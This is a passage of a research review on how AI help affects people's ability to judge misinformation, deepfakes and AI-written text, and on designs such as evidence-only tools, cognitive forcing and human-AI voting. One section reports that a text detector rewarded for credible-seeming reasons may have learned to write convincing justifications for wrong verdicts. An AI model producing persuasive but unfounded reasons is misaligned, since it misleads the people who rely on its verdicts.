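Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, imagines three groups taking a later test without AI. Those who practised with AI score 70%, those who practised alone score 70%, and those who did not practise score 60%. The AI users would have learned as much as they would have alone. If they had scored 90% while using the tool, Trattner would call the extra 20 points "verification on loan".

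People who use AI may also improve at a task, but by less than they would have without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a practice phase. Everyone got better at solving them unaided, but scores rose by 1.95 among people who practised without AI and by 1.32 among those with cheap access to it. That gap could be chance. If it is real, the AI users gained less from practice but did not lose skill they already had.

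### A month of conversations with a chatbot

The main evidence that AI help weakens judgement about what is true comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 67 people through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants first judged four news items alone. Each item was a headline with a picture, and half were real and half fake. Participants then discussed the same four items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with access to Google Search, and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

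Accuracy rose by about 21 points after the conversations. People who had started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers had first removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot got wrong.

On the new items, unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, or about 0.6 fewer correct answers per person. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

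It is hard to know how much of this decline the chatbot caused, because nobody in the study did the same task without it. People may get bored by their third session of judging headlines. If a comparison group had dropped by 10 points, the AI would account for only about five of the 15. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a group to tell whether people lost skill, but still conclude that the chatbot undermines long-term judgement.

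Harder fakes in the last session could also have produced what looks like a loss of skill. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between news items, and the whole pool was only 49 items.

Tiredness could also have contributed. The unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, and in later weeks it included two extra items that people had seen before, which the analysis left out. The judgements people made at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, are a better measure of lasting skill. Compared with week 0, accuracy on those judgements was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper decline at the end of sessions came at least partly from fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI.

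Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. These losses cannot have produced the decline, because the analysis compares each of the remaining 67 people with their own earlier results. However, the losses make it less certain that other people would respond the same way.

The study gives good evidence that the conversations didn't teach people to spot fakes. Over the month, 18 of the 67 participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them, but the group's unaided accuracy never reliably improved. So people's sense of having learned from a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they have.

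### Learning to check, or learning to accept

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) did include comparison groups when testing their AI fact-checking system of the same name. They recruited 961 Americans to judge whether evidence supported or refuted claims from fact-checking sites, such as the claim that Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. One group read Althea's verdict with the supporting evidence, another worked through the evidence with Althea step by step, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked claims themselves using any websites or tools they liked. Ten days later, people judged claims again without Althea. The table shows the accuracy of those who returned.

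| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict and evidence | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Althea's step-by-step guidance | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 75.8% | not tested | 77.1% |

People who had used Althea scored eight or nine points higher on claims they had seen before than people who had read the news, but no higher on new claims. Someone who remembers that the Duolingo story was true will get it right again without knowing how anyone checked it, so a test with repeated claims can't show whether she learned to check.

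Familiarity also distorts the results for repeated claims. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have come across it before, whether or not it is true. Familiarity with a false claim therefore lowers people's scores on it, while remembering the verdict raises them. The familiarity effect may be why the news readers, who were not told which claims were true, dropped by 8.9 points on the repeated claims. Their decline also shows that accuracy can fall between sessions without any AI.

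The new claims are a fairer test of judgement, and the results show no sign that Althea weakened it. Its users scored 0.6 and 2.7 points below the news readers, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate loss or gain. The fall from about 85% to below 60% on repeated claims mostly measures the effect of taking Althea away, because people had its help when they scored about 85%.

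The study's weakest comparison is with people who searched on their own. Their 77.1% suggests that AI users missed out on valuable practice, but the researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 45.8% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. When Churina and colleagues made worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, the group's lead shrank to four or five points and was no longer statistically significant.

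A 16-point lead would also be surprisingly large after one short session. Another claim in the study, that a company backed by Bill Gates has made butter in a laboratory, is difficult to judge by reasoning alone. Some people in this group may have looked up the new claims out of habit, in which case the score partly reflects access to the web. The researchers didn't log the sources people consulted. Looking things up is a useful habit to have learned, but the other groups might have scored just as well if they had searched too.

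### More tests of what remains

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in the United States, India and Singapore, using genuine photographs with false captions. Some participants discussed the pictures with a chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict. Others read a fact-check, received only links to sources, or got no correction. About a week later, 2,142 of the participants judged pictures without help.

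Right after the session, the chatbot group scored about 0.07 points higher than the uncorrected group on a five-point accuracy scale. Over the following week it lost about 0.10 points relative to that group, a borderline significant decline, so the chatbot users ended up roughly where they would have been without it. Jaidka and colleagues see signs of something worse than a fading benefit in India, where the chatbot group also declined on claims it had never discussed. But the American chatbot group did better than the uncorrected group in one of their tests on later items, so I think it is safer to conclude that the chatbot gave a small benefit that faded.

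Trattner reports a study in which 552 Americans practised judging health claims with an AI or with sources alone. The 474 who returned, typically after eight days, judged 16 new claims without AI. The study found no reliable difference between people who had seen the AI's answer first and those who had seen the evidence first. The study had no group that skipped practice, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got weaker.

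All of these studies involved at most three sessions with an AI, too few to count as regular use. The closest evidence on regular use comes from medicine. Trattner cites an observational study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying because finding growths resembles looking for fakes, but other changes over the same period could explain some of it. He also cites an experiment on a decision-making task that found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning after AI help.

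### Why judgement might weaken

The simplest explanation for any weakening is lack of practice. Trattner (2026) proposes in *Verification Learning Theory* that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves. Suppose someone reads that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial on trained athletes. Asking whether the trial studied the right people gives them practice with a rule that works on other claims, which they miss if they just copy the AI's answer, "insufficient evidence".

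This theory predicts that people will learn more from an assistant they believe is fallible than from one they believe is always right, because they will check the fallible one more often. The advantage should disappear when the task can't be completed without checking. So far, Trattner has explored these predictions only in simulations.

If lack of practice is the cause, the loss should build up slowly and be largest among people who would otherwise have checked a lot. Practice may do little to improve people's ability to spot fakes by eye or ear, so they may not have much to lose without it. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), people played an online game in which they judged whether voices were real and were told the answer each time. Accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, then levelled off. What people do learn can also last.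 *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) retested 342 people five months after they had trained on deepfake faces and found no significant decline in accuracy. A 15-point drop in four weeks, as in Rani's study, is therefore hard to explain by lack of practice alone.

A shift in responsibility could work much faster. Someone who expects the AI to catch fakes may stop looking hard for them, much as Skitka's students missed events that their automated aid failed to announce. If so, people should miss more fakes without wrongly doubting more real items, and the effect should appear soon after they use the AI and fade once they get used to judging alone. Rani's results fit this fairly well, since the decline was on fakes and was clearest at the end of sessions. But harder fakes or tiredness could produce much the same results.

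There is better evidence that AI help can reduce effort for a short time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions. In the better controlled one, people practised with or without GPT-5 and then tried three problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed, although they had done about equally well on a test beforehand. The final problems came right after the AI was removed without warning, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

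People may also learn the AI's answer without learning its method. If so, they should do better on claims they have already discussed with it, and no better or worse than before on new ones. This explanation fits the Althea results best, and it is much less worrying than the other two. A person who asks a chatbot about a rumour and remembers the answer is better informed, even if she is no better at checking the next rumour.

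These studies mostly don't test the skill regular users will need most, which is noticing when the AI is wrong. Rani's study excluded the items its chatbot had misjudged, Liu's gave the AI the correct solutions in advance, and the assistant in Trattner's health study always showed the right answer. People who use AI verdicts every day will usually have the tool at hand, so getting worse at judging without it may do them little harm. It would be more harmful if they became less able to catch its mistakes, and these tests could all miss that decline.

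## Which designs help people judge for themselves?

People who use AI verdicts every day mostly need to notice when a verdict is wrong. Designs meant to help them differ in how much of the judging they leave to the person. A tool can show only evidence and let the person decide, or a formula can combine the person's judgement with the AI's so that nobody has to weigh the two.

### Evidence without a verdict

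A tool can find the relevant passages in a source and leave the reader to judge whether they support an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 Americans, who checked answers that an AI had drawn from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, so about 30% were wrong.

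One group could read the whole article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. A third saw a language model's explanation of whether the article supported the answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
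|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The small differences in overall accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who read explanations accepted nearly everything, including about three in five of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that gave the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3), but they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article.

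The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage in one way. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but used the same model to answer and to check, and told it to justify the answer. Its output sometimes explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those cases. A model with neutral instructions would probably have exposed more of the errors. The result is better evidence of how a persuasive justification affects readers than of how a real second check does.

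The best design also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 10 answers in 100 had been wrong and people had kept the same habits, those who read explanations would have judged 92 correctly, compared with 89 for those who read the whole article and 84 for those who read the passages. Readers of explanations would have accepted six of the ten wrong answers. Readers of passages would have accepted only two, but would have rejected 14 right answers. Passages therefore suit readers for whom missing an error would be serious, while explanations suit those who mainly want to save time.

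Passages worked less well when an answer summarised several parts of the article. People with the whole article did best on those answers, while people with passages tended to reject them, perhaps because three paragraphs couldn't settle the question. Passages also require a source, which a doubtful statistic usually has. The equivalent for a picture is the original photograph, but a scene that a generator invented has no original.

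### Deciding before seeing the verdict

A second approach, called cognitive forcing, keeps the verdict but makes people think before they can use it. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which predates today's chatbots. It compared ordinary AI recommendations, which came with explanations, with three cognitive forcing versions. One made people decide before they saw the recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third made them ask for it. The 199 participants followed fewer wrong recommendations with these versions than with the ordinary one. However, they gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

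Deciding first can also reduce accuracy. People who have committed to an answer are less likely to accept the AI's verdict, even when it is right, which may be partly why people so often rejected good advice about deepfake videos. Asking for a judgement first is therefore most useful when the AI is no better than the person, or when following a wrong verdict would do serious harm.

Even then, a first judgement doesn't always protect people. SmishX wrongly cleared a phishing text, and most of the people who had recognised it as phishing gave up their correct answer when they saw the verdict. A first judgement helps most when it rests on something the person can still point to after seeing the verdict.

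A chatbot could easily ask "What do you think, and why?" before it answers a question about a picture. The ratings in the 2021 experiment suggest that many users would find this annoying, and they could switch to a chatbot that answers straight away. An employer or a university can require this step of its staff more easily than a company can require it of customers.

### Reasons and highlights

Adding an explanation to a verdict helps when the reason is easier to check than the original question, and when a wrong verdict would come with a reason that looks wrong. Anyone could check Gemini's point about the fused cutlery in the altered picture of Elon Musk at the state dinner. Grok's output cited accurate details as evidence that the same picture was real, so a reader who checked them would have become more confident in a false verdict.

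Si and colleagues tested the ChatGPT of the time as a fact-checking aid in a 2023 experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. According to Irons and colleagues, they found that its explanations made fact-checking efficient, but that people were more likely to accept false claims when its evidence supported them.

One remedy is to have the model argue both for and against a claim. Irons and colleagues report that this has shown promise and may reduce overreliance without eliminating it. Overreliance can't be eliminated this way because the reader still has to judge which argument is better, and the true one isn't always more persuasive, as the conspiracy-theory experiments showed. If both are equally persuasive and she can't check either, she still can't tell whether the claim is true, but she knows that the question is open.

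There is only weak evidence that explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of advice with explanations, on reviews and skin cancer, and found no clear overall improvement in this ability. In the skin cancer study, dermatologists did no better when they saw the AI's reasons than when they saw only its diagnosis.

**Marked images.** Some tools colour the suspicious regions of a picture or video, but Josephs and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the colouring engaged people no more than a text verdict did. They exaggerated the flaws instead. Their program predicts where a fake face has flaws that people can notice, then magnifies the movement there, so that the face ripples and warps. Viewers shown ordinary fakes caught 73% of them, while viewers shown the exaggerated versions caught 95%. When only one video in five was fake, the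 figures were 55% and 95%.

In a second experiment, people first judged a video alone and then saw either a text verdict or the exaggerated video. The two worked equally well for fakes that were easy to spot. For harder ones, people who saw the exaggerated video were more accurate because they changed their answers more often. But the tool in this experiment was always right. A false alarm would make a genuine face ripple, and a viewer could easily think the distortion was in the original video. Because the exaggerated video presents the tool's verdict in a form that looks like evidence, it could increase reliance on wrong verdicts as much as on right ones.

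**Explained text detection.** A teacher who has only an AI score has nothing specific to ask the student about. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents a detector that marks passages and explains why each one looks human or AI-written. In one AI-written text, it marked a description of a system with two servers, with one acting as "both" the server and the other as the client. A reader can see that this makes no sense, and a student could reply that it was a clumsy sentence.

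The detector had an AUC of 0.927 on 5,000 texts, the highest of the open detectors compared. Closed commercial detectors were not included. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it caught 64% of the AI texts. The evidence on its explanations is much weaker. Five language models preferred them to comments by human experts 72% of the time, but no human readers took part. Creo and Ranganath warn that explanations can anchor people to a wrong verdict.

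The way they trained the detector adds to that worry. They rewarded it for reasons that another language model rated as credible, and in some training runs they gave it the correct label in advance. This may have taught it to write convincing reasons for whatever verdict it reached. When they examined some of its failures, they often found no sign of who had written the text. Any specific reason would be misleading for such texts, so "cannot tell" would be a better answer.

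### Combining judgements by rule

The designs described so far all depend on people weighing the AI's output well, which the experiments suggest they do badly. Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid confirmation tree, which avoids this step. A person and an AI judge the same item without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

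Suppose that people judge 66% of videos correctly and the AI judges 78% correctly, as in the deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, and that their mistakes are all independent. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 videos.

| First person | AI | Videos | Second person needed? | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 515 | No | 515 |
| Right | Wrong | 145 | Yes | 96 |
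| Wrong | Right | 265 | Yes | 175 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 75 | No | 0 |

The method gets 786 videos right and needs a second person for 410. If p is a person's accuracy and a is the AI's, the general formula is:

accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The tree is more accurate than one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. It overrules the AI only when both people disagree with the AI, so it is more accurate than the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are right more often than the AI. Two people who are each right 66% of the time are right about 79% of the time when they agree (0.66² ÷ (0.66² + 0.34²)). The AI in the example was right 78% of the time, so the tree is barely more accurate than the AI alone.

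The tree is less accurate than the AI alone when the AI is much better than people. If people recognise AI-written essays 70% of the time and a detector is right 97% of the time, the tree is right 90% of the time. It suits tasks such as judging video, where people and machines are closer in ability.

The fairer comparison is with the usual practice of giving people the verdict as advice. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to ten existing datasets, using every possible pair of people who had judged an item without help. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 on average. The gain was 4.6 points for deepfake videos and 3 points for the headlines in DeVerna's experiment, though the difference for headlines could be due to chance.

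The tree did better because it used more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the same correct verdict as advice switched to it only 34% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong. In those disagreements, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who got advice, partly because people tend to get the same items wrong as the AI. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains were larger than the losses.

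The tree also beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It lost three, all on hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people. People did better on those reviews when they saw the AI's verdict along with its accuracy or an explanation.

Compared with getting advice, weak judges gained 17 points when a strong judge broke the tie but lost one point when another weak judge did. An organisation could therefore have junior staff judge first and save its experts for the disagreements. Experts would still have plenty to do, because between a fifth and a half of the items in the ten datasets needed a second person.

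Nobody in this study used the tree for real decisions. The people had judged alone, without knowing that someone else might make the final decision. Skitka's work on automation suggests that people make less effort when they share a task, so the first judges might become less careful if they knew, which would shrink the advantage.

### Pooling crowds and machines

Pooling more judges can achieve much more. For *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) recruited 200 people and trained 95 versions of published deepfake detectors. Half of the people judged videos from a standard benchmark, mostly well-framed YouTube footage. The other half judged a mix of real videos and deepfakes made from them. Volunteers had filmed the real videos at home on their own devices, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a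 cupboard. The idea came from an American judge who had asked the team for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, which AI detectors failed to classify correctly.

The researchers averaged people's probability ratings for each video, giving more weight to those who had judged other videos more accurately. They did the same for the 95 detectors, then weighted the two averages equally so that the detectors wouldn't outweigh a handful of people.

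| Who judged | Benchmark videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74% | 78% |
| One detector, on average | 61% | 54% |
| People pooled | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors pooled | 87% | 61% |
| Both pooled | 94% | 92% |

On the benchmark, people and machines together did better than either alone. People's errors were mostly missed fakes, while the detectors' were mostly genuine videos flagged as fake, so the errors partly cancelled out. According to the University of Florida (2026), people in its own deepfake experiment appeared to notice odd movement, expressions and timing that algorithms struggled to interpret. On the home videos, adding the detectors gave no benefit but did almost no harm, probably because the pooled detectors were rarely confident when they were wrong, so people's ratings decided most cases.

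Most of the improvement came from combining several people's ratings. Each video received about six human ratings. If six people were each right 74% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 89% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. The pooled ratings were also right 89% of the time. The same calculation for the home videos gives 93%, which also matches the observed result. Josephs and colleagues likewise found that the majority of viewers judged 84% of videos correctly. That figure was still 82% when fakes were rare, even though individual viewers missed far more of them. It fell to 72% when the videos were blurred.

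A newsroom or a platform could assemble such a panel, though someone at home with a suspicious clip couldn't. It would have to collect people's judgements before showing them any verdict, because viewers who had all seen the same verdict would not make independent mistakes. To weight the judgements, it would also need some videos whose origin it already knew.

### Who has the final say?

These rules are open to the objection that they take the final decision away from the person. Berger and colleagues reply that a human approves every outcome in their method, since either the first person or the tie-breaker has reached the same answer. This is true, but the first person may still be overruled by someone who never heard her reasons. Pooling does not guarantee human approval. If people lean slightly towards "real" and the detectors lean more strongly towards "fake", the average is "fake" even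 though most of the people disagreed.

A rule that averages scores or counts votes also ignores what only one person knows. For example, a photographer who took a picture shouldn't be outvoted on whether it is genuine. Someone must also be able to answer for an accusation, as the Newby case showed, because an average score of 0.58 gives the accused person nothing to challenge.

Letting people overrule the combined answer without limit can waste most of its benefit, as it did in Kleinberg and Verschuere's lie-detection experiment. A reasonable compromise is to let a person overrule it if she records a reason that the other judges couldn't have taken into account. Where the result could lead to punishment, the combined answer should only be used to choose which cases a person examines closely. A platform deciding whether to label a picture can rely on the combined answer more, if users can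 appeal.

### Training people to inspect images

People could also learn to spot fakes without help from AI. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson, using results from 1,112 Americans. The most effective lesson was a list of common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, each with an example picture. People who saw it identified 74.3% of AI-made images, compared with 68.8% for those who saw the list without pictures and 61.3% for those who had no lesson. A game, an explanation of how image generators work, and ten practice rounds with feedback made no detectable difference.

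Two weeks later, no group did detectably better than people who had no lesson. People who saw the illustrated list recognised 80% of real photographs, compared with 84% for people who had no lesson, so the list may also have made them doubt real images. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't increase scepticism, but their test was inconclusive. If the four-point drop is real, the illustrated list improves overall accuracy only where more than about a quarter of the images are fake. In a feed with one fake in a hundred, it would lower accuracy by about four points.

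*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* reports longer-lasting gains from more specific training. The 524 participants learned either general signs of fake faces or the typical flaws of one generator, such as the overly perfect style of GPT-5's portraits. Accuracy on single images in a GPT-5 test stayed at about 75% with general training but rose from 82% to 94% with training on GPT-5's flaws. General training lowered accuracy from 88% to 81% in a test with images from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, because people began to doubt real photographs.

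Each person given the specific training was tested on fakes from only the generator she had studied, an advantage nobody has online. The study also had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the gains. The five-month retest reused images people had already seen, and its new images weren't matched in difficulty.

Feedback gives smaller gains. Hashmi and colleagues corrected people's judgments of deepfake videos, then had them judge the same videos again. The odds of a right answer rose by 23%, which is about five percentage points when accuracy is near 60%. Some of that gain may come from people remembering particular videos.

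What people learn may also go out of date. *DF26* (2026) describes a new collection of deepfake videos that students, mostly from technical universities, judged alongside two earlier collections. They identified 53% of the new fakes, compared with 75% and 70% of those in the earlier collections, although they could watch each video up to ten times. Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. People in the study of faces found GPT-5's portraits easier to identify than those of StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. But a lesson about merged fingers is useful only while generators still make that mistake. Teaching people to find the original source of a picture should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on visible flaws.

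### What Article 14 asks of an interface

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output, disregard it, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include lie detectors used by police or migration authorities, but a chatbot that answers questions about a photograph would not normally qualify. For remote biometric identification, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits, the article generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the second judge in the confirmation tree, except that the two people already know what the system concluded.

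A warning about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong advice. An overseer also can't be aware of her own bias if she never finds out which verdicts were wrong.

An interface could show the overseer how often she accepts wrong verdicts and rejects right ones. It would record her own judgement before the verdict appears, at least for a sample of cases, and include old cases with known answers, some with wrong verdicts. It could then report, for example, that she had accepted 12 of 20 wrong verdicts and rejected 5 of 40 right ones. With only 20 wrong verdicts, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so the interface would have to collect results over months. The phishing experiments, in which feedback on individual decisions improved people's reliance, suggest that this could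 work. The overseer would also need enough time to look at the evidence, and a manager who doesn't count every override as a delay.
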